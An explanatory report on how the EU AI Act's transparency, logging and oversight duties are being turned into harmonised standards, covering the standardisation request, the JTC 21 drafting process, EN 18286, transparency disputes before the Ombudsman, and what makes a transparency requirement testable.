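# How harmonised technical standards turn AI transparency obligations into testable requirements

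## What does the AI Act ask providers to make transparent, and what is a harmonised standard?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages up to August 2028. The law sorts AI by risk. It bans nine practices, leaves most systems nearly free of duties, and places its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems. Some of these are sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring as examples. Annex I covers the others, which are AI systems in products that EU law already regulates, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery.

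A company that develops a credit-scoring system and sells it under its own name is the system's provider, and a bank that uses it to judge loan applications is a deployer. The bank usually did not build the system and may be unable to inspect it. According to the Commission, the EU's executive body, it is "often not possible to find out why" an AI system reached a decision, so an applicant treated unfairly may be unable to show it. Lawmakers responded with duties that fall mainly on the provider, because it designs the system and knows the most about it.

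### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

The Act does not formally define transparency, but recital 27 comes closest. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law that guide its interpretation but create no duties. *Transparency Obligations*, an online commentary on the Act, quotes the recital's description of transparency as developing and using AI in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability", while also telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and informing deployers of its capabilities and limits. PANELFIT, a European research project that wrote guidelines on data and technology ethics, similarly divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. In short, transparency means making appropriate information about an AI system available to those who need it, and a provider can do much of that with documents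 alone.

Explainability is the ability to give reasons for an output in terms a person can understand. The bank's system has some explainability if it can report that an applicant scored low because of two missed payments and a short employment history.

Interpretability is how far a person can understand how a model or system produces its outputs. The word causes confusion because people also use it for the easier task of knowing what an output means. A loan officer can interpret an *output*, such as a score of 80, by knowing the repayment rate associated with that score in the past. To interpret the *internal mechanism*, someone would have to know which computation inside the model turned this application into an 80. The loan officer may be able to interpret the score even if nobody, including the provider, can interpret the mechanism. Explanations don't necessarily reveal the mechanism,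 since a system can give plausible reasons that have little to do with its actual computation.

The articles on high-risk systems require that deployers be able to interpret the output or the logs, but not the model. *Recital 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, goes further, stating that providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can "understand how the AI system works". That phrase is not in the binding article on transparency.

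### The four duties

Articles 11 to 14 contain the duties that matter most here. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Of these four articles, it changed only Article 11, where it reduced the paperwork for smaller companies.

Article 11 of the European Commission's consolidated text requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain products, that the system meets the requirements. Annex IV of the same text sets out the minimum contents. These include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, what the provider designed it to optimise for, the relevance of its different parameters, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also assess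 which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs.

Under Article 12, in the European Commission's text, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, follow the system after its sale and monitor it in operation. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that publishes engineering guidance on the Act, notes that the Act contains no specific guidance on what data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

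Article 13 is the AI Act's main article on transparency. It requires providers to design a system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, tested accuracy and foreseeable risks.

Article 14 of the European Commission's text covers human oversight, in which a person puts those instructions to use. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) paraphrases as overtrust in AI outputs. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify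 measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The words that bear on interpretability are few enough to set side by side.

| Provision | What the provider owes | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1) | A design that lets deployers "interpret a system's output" | "sufficiently transparent" |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iv) | A description of the system's capabilities to provide information "relevant to explain its output" | "where applicable" |
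| Article 13(3)(b)(vii) | Information "to enable deployers to interpret the output" | "where applicable" |
| Article 13(3)(d) | A description of technical measures "to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" | none |
| Article 13(3)(f) | A description of mechanisms that let deployers "collect, store and interpret the logs" | "where relevant" |
| Article 14(4)(c) | A system that enables overseers "to correctly interpret" its output | "as appropriate and proportionate" |

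The second row only requires the provider to describe whatever capabilities the system has for explaining its output, so a provider whose system has none could argue that the item does not apply. Article 13(1), however, governs the design itself. If deployers cannot interpret the output without an explanation tool, a provider who leaves the tool out may breach that article, depending on what "sufficiently" means.

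### No method and no threshold

The Act does not specify what counts as sufficiently transparent. Suppose three providers each sell banks a system that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100. The first supplies a page showing what share of past applicants repaid at each score. The second adds a list of the five factors that moved each score the most. The third tests 50 loan officers and reports that 45 of them read the scores correctly. All three can argue that their systems are sufficiently transparent. Articles 11 to 14 do not specify whether the page is enough, whether the list of factors must match the model's actual computation, or whether 45 out of 50 is a pass.

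Some of the Act's requirements are exact enough for an inspector to check easily, such as the logging checklist for biometric identification. Article 14(5) also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a biometric match before a deployer acts on it, with an exception for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The accuracy requirement is less specific. Article 13 obliges the provider to state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, but doesn't set the level it must reach. For the interpretation of outputs, the Act specifies neither a target nor a metric to report.

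Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the metrics that the provider used to measure accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements" of the same section of the Act. Transparency is one of those requirements, so on a strict reading a provider should be able to show how it measured transparency. But the provider chooses both the measure and the passing score.

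Drafting a law this way is reasonable, because a radiologist reading a scan and a recruiter reading a ranked list of candidates need different things from a system, and any explanation method lawmakers wrote into the Act in 2024 might have become outdated. But a provider cannot tell from the text alone when it has done enough, nor can an inspector tell when to object.

### Other transparency duties in the same law

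Several other provisions use similar language for different purposes. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's guidance on AI-generated content, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system and to mark generated content in machine-readable form, and deployers to disclose deepfakes. Articles 53 and 55 set documentation duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most advanced models must also, in the European Commission's summary, assess and mitigate systemic risks. In the European Commission's text, Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer about the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

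The rules for models and the rules for high-risk systems both apply when a provider builds a high-risk system on another company's model. A company that builds CV-sorting software on a large language model cannot document the parts of the model it has no access to. The amended Article 25(4), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider of the high-risk system needs to comply.

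### Essential requirements and voluntary standards

The open wording of Articles 11 to 14 follows the EU's "New Approach" to product law. Since 1985, as the European Ombudsman describes it, EU legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European harmonised standards. The law states the result a product must achieve, and engineers and other experts then write down a way to achieve it.

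A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. In its questions and answers, the Commission lists ten areas the standards should cover, including logging, transparency and information for users, and human oversight. Each standard cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, will have an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements they support.

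Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and the legal duty is the same either way. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to list the harmonised standards a provider has applied or, if it has applied none, to describe in detail "the solutions adopted" to meet the requirements.

A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity: authorities must start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. If a national authority doubts that a bank's scoring system is transparent enough, and the provider followed a cited standard on transparency, the authority has to show what is wrong. Without the standard, the provider has to make the case from its own documentation. The presumption is a large advantage when a requirement is as loosely worded as "sufficiently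 transparent", so the standard's criteria for sufficiency will in practice become the benchmark for most of the market.

The presumption of conformity arises only once the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists this condition among its highlights. A draft standard therefore gives a provider no presumption, and neither does an international standard unless European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it. In its questions and answers, the Commission expects CEN and CENELEC to publish the first harmonised standards for the AI Act in 2026. The Commission reviews whether to cite them only after publication.

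Under Article 40, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, even a cited standard confers the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirement in question. If a transparency standard covered instructions for use thoroughly but barely covered the interpretation of outputs, a provider who followed it fully would have a presumption for the instructions and little for the rest. An authority can also rebut the presumption with evidence. The provider must still go through conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the requirements, although following a standard makes this easier.

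Codes of practice, like harmonised standards, are voluntary documents that help companies comply, but they "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to the recitals of the Omnibus in the Official Journal of the European Union. The Commission has endorsed one such code for general-purpose models.

### The dates now in force

The duties in Articles 11 to 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers. Machinery is treated separately, because the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by 2 August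 2028.

Lawmakers gave missing standards as one reason for delaying the whole set of high-risk requirements. According to the Omnibus recitals, the "delayed preparation of standards", late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The delay suggests that they did not think most companies could work from the Act's articles alone.

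The new dates are fixed, though. The recitals urge the Commission to have standards and other support ready in time, but the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, does not make the start of the duties conditional on this. If the transparency standard is late again, providers will still have to make their systems sufficiently transparent and defend their own interpretation of what that means.

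Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider who first sells a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and does not change its design can keep selling it to private employers without ever complying with Article 13. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

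## How does a duty in the Act become a European standard, and who writes it?

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission. The Commission has sent CEN and CENELEC two requests for the AI Act. The first, M/593, dates from May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The second, M/613, replaced it in June 2025 and follows the final law. As private organisations, CEN and CENELEC could have refused either request. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye.

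Once CEN and CENELEC accept a request, a committee of experts writes a draft, the national bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to cite the resulting standard in the Official Journal. By October 2026 only one AI Act standard had completed all these steps, and it does not cover Article 13.

### What the request asks for

M/613 is formally the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Its first annex lists the ten areas the standards must cover, and its second sets out what they must contain. In the two-sentence section on transparency, the Commission asks for specifications on transparency and information for deployers, which must "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 13". The committee has to decide what it means for a deployer to interpret an output and how reliably deployers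 must be able to do so, because the request doesn't explain either.

The Commission gives accuracy more attention than transparency. The standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics and levels, and where justified must also supply metrics for particular kinds of system. The Commission could have written a similar paragraph on transparency, for example asking providers to measure how often deployers read an output correctly, but it did not.

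The Commission set a general rule for all ten areas. "Where applicable", harmonised standards must include testing methods, "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance". But a drafter who thinks nobody can yet measure interpretability well could argue that the rule does not apply to it.

The request also limits how ambitious the standards have to be. They must take account of the state of the art, which the Commission defines as technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and counts as good practice, and which does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". Much of the work on reading a model's internal mechanism is still experimental, so the committee can probably leave it out and still satisfy the request.

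CEN and CENELEC may build on international ISO/IEC standards, but only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The European Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, as a way to meet Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that the standard uses a different concept of risk from the Act and has a different overall objective. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company can manage the risks to its own goals without reducing those harms.

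### Drafting in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Experts join through their national standards bodies and divide into working groups. Working Group 2, for example, handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small companies.

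Seven Commission officials take part as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write the text or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts. According to the Commission, the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

Much of a standard's force depends on four verbs. In ordinary English they overlap, but standards writers give each a fixed meaning. This table illustrates them with invented clauses about the credit-scoring system that a bank buys.

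| Verb | Meaning | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | The provider shall test whether loan officers read the score correctly. |
| should | Recommendation | The provider should test at least 50 loan officers. |
| may | Permission | The provider may run the test online. |
| can | Possibility | Loan officers can misread scores close to the cut-off. |

A provider that tested five loan officers would conform to these clauses, because the number 50 appears only in a recommendation. The clauses also contain no acceptance criterion (a stated result that separates a pass from a fail). They require only that the provider run the test, so it would still conform if all five officers misread the score. To find out what a transparency standard demands, a reader can therefore look first for the word "shall" and then for the result the clause requires.

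The Act defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt after deployment. In a standard, "may" grants permission, so the October 2025 draft of the quality management standard changes the word to "can", with a note explaining that the verb expresses a possibility.

The same draft also puts its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an annex marked "informative", and such annexes contain guidance but no requirements.

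### Enquiry, vote and citation

When a working group finishes a draft, CEN and CENELEC send it to enquiry as a prEN. The national bodies collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft. JTC 21 then normally revises the text, and the national bodies hold a second ballot, called the formal vote, on whether to accept the final version. If the standard passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish it as an EN, and each national body must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

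The Commission must then verify that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, according to a checklist for Commission officials. If it does, the Commission must cite the standard without delay.

For many product laws the Commission can hire outside consultants to assess the standards. For the AI Act it has decided to use its own staff, mainly from the AI Office, which supervises how the Act is put into practice, with support from the Joint Research Centre. They will still use the consultants' checklist. According to the European Commission, the checklist includes these criteria:

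- The wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests are reproducible and can show compliance "in an objectively verifiable manner".
- Requirements concern the design and properties of the product, rather than the competence or resources of the company.

A clause stating that explanations "shall be appropriate for the deployer" would have trouble meeting the first criterion, because two assessors could disagree about what is appropriate. A clause requiring the provider to employ an explainability specialist would fail the third. If the Commission applied the checklist strictly, it would push transparency standards towards measurable results. No transparency standard has reached this stage, so it is unknown how strictly the Commission will apply it.

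The Commission also needs Annex ZA, the table that maps the standard's clauses to legal provisions. One row might link a clause on explanation tools to Article 13(3)(d), the duty to describe technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. Under M/613, the annex must also list any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out. A clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering a legal requirement. These rules stop a provider from claiming more than the standard supports.

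A missing annex can be enough to prevent a standard from being cited. CEN prepared a standard on biobanks, which store biological samples for research, in response to another European Commission request. The Commission did not cite the 2020 version because it had no Annex Z, the general name for annexes of this type, so CEN had to revise it.

After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still formally object that it does not satisfy the law, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If finished standards are found inadequate before citation, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it could issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards.

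### EN 18286, the first standard to be cited

EN 18286, which covers the quality management system a provider must run, went to enquiry on 30 October 2025. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that a formal vote on the standard closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a regulatory tracker, gives 12 July as the adoption date in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

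Getting from enquiry to citation took just under a year. At that pace, any standard that enters enquiry after mid-December 2026 will not be cited by 2 December 2027, when the duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III begin to apply.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links EN 18286 to Article 17. The standard's Annex ZA may cover slightly more than that article, because M/613 called for the same standard to include post-market monitoring and to be the main place for covering technical documentation under Article 11. The October 2025 draft has clauses on both.

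For Article 13, however, the CEN draft lists transparency among the essential requirements that a provider must plan for, but lets the provider choose how to meet it. The provider can use a cited harmonised standard, common specifications adopted by the Commission, another standard, or some other technical solution. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and relies on a solution it developed itself after a detailed risk assessment.

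A company that sells credit-scoring software could therefore follow EN 18286 completely and have a documented transparency strategy, but gain no presumption that the strategy is good enough. By October 2026, EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard the Commission had cited, so no provider could yet claim a presumption of conformity with Article 13.

The citation also suggests that the Commission applies its checklist with some flexibility. The checklist asks for requirements on the product, but the draft's requirements typically begin "The provider shall". This is hard to avoid in a quality management standard, because Article 17 regulates the company. A transparency standard that asked only for company procedures would be harder to justify, because Article 13 regulates the design of the system.

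### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

M/593 gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards. In September 2024 they told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed. M/613 then moved the deadline to 31 August 2025 on the grounds that the subject was technically complex and new, but the Commission signed M/613 only ten weeks before that date. CEN and CENELEC missed that date too. EN 18286, the first of the standards to be published, reached enquiry only two months after the deadline.

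The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise their committees, met on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If a draft did well enough at enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could also publish it without a formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

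Some committee members objected. The shortcut limits what an enquiry comment can achieve. Suppose the transparency draft required "clear" explanations but gave no way to test clarity, and the Dutch national body proposed a test. Normally, JTC 21 could add the test before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, if the draft passed, the proposal would have to wait for the next version of the standard. If the Commission cited the version without a test, providers could rely on it in the meantime. The small drafting group makes this worse, because most of the committee would see those six texts only near the end.

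CEN-CENELEC defended the package as an "exceptional and temporary measure" that balanced speed against inclusiveness and consensus. They said the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders, the working groups would see each draft before it, and JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. They had also consulted the European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests.

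The defence is partly convincing. Leaving each provider to interpret the Act alone favours companies with large legal departments, so a cited standard with a weak clause may still be better than none. But authorities would have to argue against the weak clause case by case until a new version replaced it. That version might not arrive soon, since the committee had already missed two deadlines for the first.

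EN 18286 apparently did not need the shortcut, since it went to a formal vote in June 2026. The Commission's request, M/613, expires on 28 February 2027, so another long delay to the remaining standards would probably require the Commission to extend or replace it again.

### Who sits on the committee

Deciding how much transparency is enough is partly a technical choice and partly a political one. An engineer can estimate how accurately loan officers read a score, but has no special authority to decide how many misread scores a society should tolerate. Critics of the process therefore care about who takes part in writing the standards.

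In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that investigates corporate lobbying, reported that companies and consultancies held more than half of the seats on JTC 21. It later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work.

The European Commission, however, reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire launched inside JTC 21 in March 2025.

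The two counts are hard to reconcile from public information. The committee's official membership list names the national body that sent each expert but not the expert's employer, so Corporate Europe Observatory had to find affiliations elsewhere. In the questionnaire, experts described themselves, and the majority it reported includes "independents", a label that could cover people who consult for industry. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check how many experts answered. Neither count shows who has the most influence, because a few people who attend every meeting can shape a text more than dozens who rarely attend.

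The Commission also argues that a large role for industry is reasonable because companies are the main users of standards, and writing them takes people who can turn legal language into technical specifications. A transparency test written without anyone who had built an AI system might indeed be impossible to carry out. But companies also have to pay for whatever the standard requires. Describing its explanation tools costs a provider much less than showing that deployers understand them, so industry experts have an incentive to prefer a standard that requires only the description.

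EU money supports some of the counterweight. The Commission gives annual grants to four stakeholder organisations, for work on all kinds of standards:

| Organisation | Represents | Average annual EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | environmental interests | €833,000 |
| ETUC | workers | €366,000 |

All four follow JTC 21, although the Commission describes ECOS as less active. ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, leads a task group on inclusiveness that began in January 2023 and publishes a public newsletter. The Commission has also paid for projects that help civil society groups and small companies take part. The funding helps these organisations join the discussion, but the national bodies vote on the standards. The Commission acknowledges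 that the organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of participating and a shortage of standardisation expertise.

### Who can read the standards and the minutes

CEN and CENELEC fund themselves partly by selling standards through their national members, and their rules keep working documents within the standardisation system. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) carries a notice that all ongoing projects are confidential, and refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

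Harmonised standards have legal effects but are sold, which can make it hard for a small provider to tell whether one is worth buying. The free catalogue sample of the EN 18286 draft contains the definitions and opening clauses but omits the table in Annex ZA, which the provider would need to learn which legal duties the standard covers.

The Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, and the Commission had refused. In March 2024 the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest exists in disclosing them. The Court had already treated such standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), where it also required the Commission to monitor how they are made.

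The Commission reads the 2024 ruling narrowly, to mean that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. On this reading, the public has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October 2026, but has no such right to the drafts on transparency, logging and human oversight. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, and that it must therefore refuse requests for them unless there is an overriding public interest.

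The same dispute extends to minutes and membership lists. In a January 2025 letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) said that both are on the standards bodies' online platform, but that data protection and copyright prevent their public release. It added that anyone interested could apply to join through a national body. That May, the organisation formally requested the agendas, minutes and experts' affiliations. The Commission's digital department replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Yet five of the department's officials have access to JTC 21's folders on the platform. The Commission can evidently consult material there, but does not consider itself to hold that material under the EU's access law.

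### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took these complaints to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model. The Ombudsman's inquiry began that September.

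The Commission rejected the model because members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude experts who work for AI providers. That is a good argument against copying all the rules, but a much weaker one against disclosure, because a committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anyone. The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that decide their own procedures, and that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect their business model. CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and to a website, an online group and the newsletter, which they described as more than they usually do for other standards.

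In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest could also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho therefore asked to meet the Commission's staff to find out which legal instruments the Commission could use to require more openness.

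The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no finding of maladministration. The Ombudsman made the decision on 25 November 2026 and announced it two days later. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested how.

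The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. Unless the Commission acts on them, the enquiry remains the main opportunity for people outside the committee to object that a draft requires too little of providers. For any draft that follows the October 2025 shortcut, their comments may come too late to change the version that providers first use.

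## When is a transparency requirement testable?

A requirement is testable if people who check the same system independently can expect to agree on whether it passes. For that, a standard has to settle four things:

- the property that the tester measures
- the test method
- the acceptance criterion
- how closely independent testers must agree when they follow the method

Article 13's "sufficiently transparent" names a property in broad terms and leaves out the rest.

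ISO and IEC, which write international standards, permit only requirements that someone can objectively verify. Their drafting rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, give "sufficiently strong" as an example of a subjective phrase to avoid. CEN and CENELEC have adapted these rules as Part 3 of their Internal Regulations, and CEN's *Reference documents* page lists a 2022 edition. Under their *Checklist* for drafters, a standard should not repeat legal requirements as its own.

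The European standard for bicycle helmets, EN 1078, contains a testable requirement. A laboratory fits the helmet to a dummy head with an accelerometer inside and drops it onto a flat steel anvil at about 5.4 metres per second, the speed of a fall from 1.5 metres. The helmet fails if the head's acceleration exceeds 250 times the acceleration due to gravity. The standard also prescribes the equipment and how to heat, chill and age the helmets beforehand, so different laboratories should get similar results. A buyer can find out exactly what a pass means, although it does not prove that the helmet is safe in every crash. For example, the test measures a straight impact but not the twisting of the head in a glancing blow.

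ISO's 2016 guide *Conformity assessment for standards writers* recommends the same features. Drafters should write requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant. A test method should cover how to choose samples, what data to record, the limits for acceptance and rejection, and how much measurement uncertainty is tolerable. It should also state the acceptable repeatability (how far results vary when one laboratory repeats the test) and reproducibility (how far they vary between laboratories).

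The guide also requires that manufacturers, buyers and independent bodies all be able to check conformity against the same standard. This matters for AI because some providers will assess their own systems, and those providers benefit most from vague requirements.

The 2024 draft text reproduced in ISO/IEC's *FprEN ISO 17007* (2025) defines a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation, whether "detailed or general", so even a vague requirement counts. But the draft also allows drafters to include test methods alongside requirements where repeatable and reproducible results depend on them.

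### Four kinds of requirement

A CV-screening tool might give each applicant a score from 0 to 100 for how well their CV matches the requirements in the job advertisement. Recruiters would use the scores to decide whom to interview, and some might misread a score of 70 as a 70% chance that the applicant would do the job well.

Article 13 requires the tool to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A standard could implement this by requiring a document to exist, the provider to follow a process, the system to have a function, or the system to achieve a measured result in a test. The clauses and numbers below are invented.

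| Requirement | Clause | What a pass proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The instructions for use shall explain what the score measures and describe common misreadings. | The explanation exists. | Recruiters have read and understood it. |
| Process | The provider shall test the score display with recruiters before release and record the findings. | The provider ran a test and kept a record. | The recruiters understood the score. |
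| Function | The system shall display five CV entries as the main reasons for each score. | The display works. | The five entries really determined the score. |
| Result | At least 80% of recruiters shall read the score correctly in the specified test. | Recruiters like those tested can read the score under test conditions. | They read it correctly on a busy working day. |

The document requirement is the easiest to test because two inspectors with the same instructions will nearly always agree on whether the explanation is there. But the requirement is also the furthest from the purpose of Article 13, because a provider can bury an accurate explanation on page 90. A standard could therefore consist entirely of testable clauses and still not establish whether anyone can interpret the output.

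The function requirement has a different weakness. An inspector can open the tool and count the five entries, but cannot see whether those entries moved the score. Checking that the explanation is faithful in this sense requires a separate measure. The reading test does not check it either, because a recruiter could pass with an unfaithful explanation on the screen.

Document and function requirements are still useful. Recruiters can hardly interpret a score that nobody has explained, so a missing explanation may be why they fail the reading test. An authority investigating a complaint also needs the instructions and the test records. The problem arises when a standard contains only these requirements and a provider treats a pass as proof that recruiters understand the tool.

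### Working out the measured result

Two laboratories could apply the requirement "At least 80% of recruiters shall read the score correctly" differently unless the standard defines a correct reading. Suppose each recruiter sees ten fictional applicants, chooses the meaning of each score from four options, and passes with at least nine right answers. Each recruiter then counts as one pass or fail. Counting every answer separately would wrongly treat 60 recruiters as 600 independent tests, because someone who misunderstands the scale will probably get most of the ten wrong.

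The standard would also have to define who takes part in the test. A provider could raise its result by choosing recruiters who already use the tool, or by training the participants for an hour just beforehand.

Now suppose that 48 out of 60 recruiters pass. That is exactly 80%, but only in this sample, and another 60 recruiters might do better or worse. The Wilson interval, a common statistical method, gives a range of plausible values for the share among all recruiters. If *p* is the share who passed, *n* is the number tested and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

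(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If 48 of 60 readers answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%. The true share could be well below 80%, so the result does not establish that the tool meets the threshold. If 55 answer correctly, the interval runs from about 82% to 96%, and the tool passes. With 54, the lower end of the interval falls just below 80%. If the standard does not say whether the share in the sample or the lower end of the interval must reach 80%, one laboratory could pass a tool with 48 correct answers and another could fail it.

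The number of recruiters tested also affects the result. Suppose that 90% of all recruiters would read the score correctly, well above the threshold. With 60 recruiters in the test and 55 needed to pass, the tool would fail more than half the time. Two laboratories testing it separately would reach opposite verdicts about half the time, even if neither made a mistake. With 250 recruiters and 213 needed to pass, the tool would pass about 99% of the time. Larger tests therefore make laboratories more likely to agree, but they cost more, which would burden small providers most.

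None of this explains why the threshold should be 80%, which remains partly a political choice.

### Why AI strains the scheme

A laboratory can drop a second helmet from the same batch and expect nearly the same reading. Results from AI systems are harder to repeat. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that a model can produce different outputs from the same input in what appears to be the same configuration. Testers can often prevent this by fixing the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices), the hardware and the software versions. But the system they test may then behave differently from the one customers use, which runs on many machines under changing loads and receives updates.

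Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the "stability of measured properties under controlled variation" rather than as identical outputs. A laboratory would first measure the system under fixed conditions, then vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use and report how much the result changes. Providers could supply a ready-made test environment so that others can rerun the measurement.

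Suppose the CV tool uses a language model to write a short explanation beside each score, and the wording differs every time. A standard that required identical explanations would rule the tool out because of harmless variation. It could instead require that more than 80% of recruiters read the score correctly with each of, say, 20 sets of explanations. This seems a sound way to handle varying wording, but it would not help if the explanations were stable but wrong.

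Updates are harder to handle because a provider may change an AI model every few weeks, while a helmet model can stay the same for years. The applicants or jobs may also change even if the AI model does not. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to separate what providers can monitor continuously, what they should test periodically and which changes require a formal reassessment. For the CV tool, a new scoring scale should trigger another reading test. A small retraining might not, but the provider should have to set the rule in advance rather than after seeing what the test would cost.

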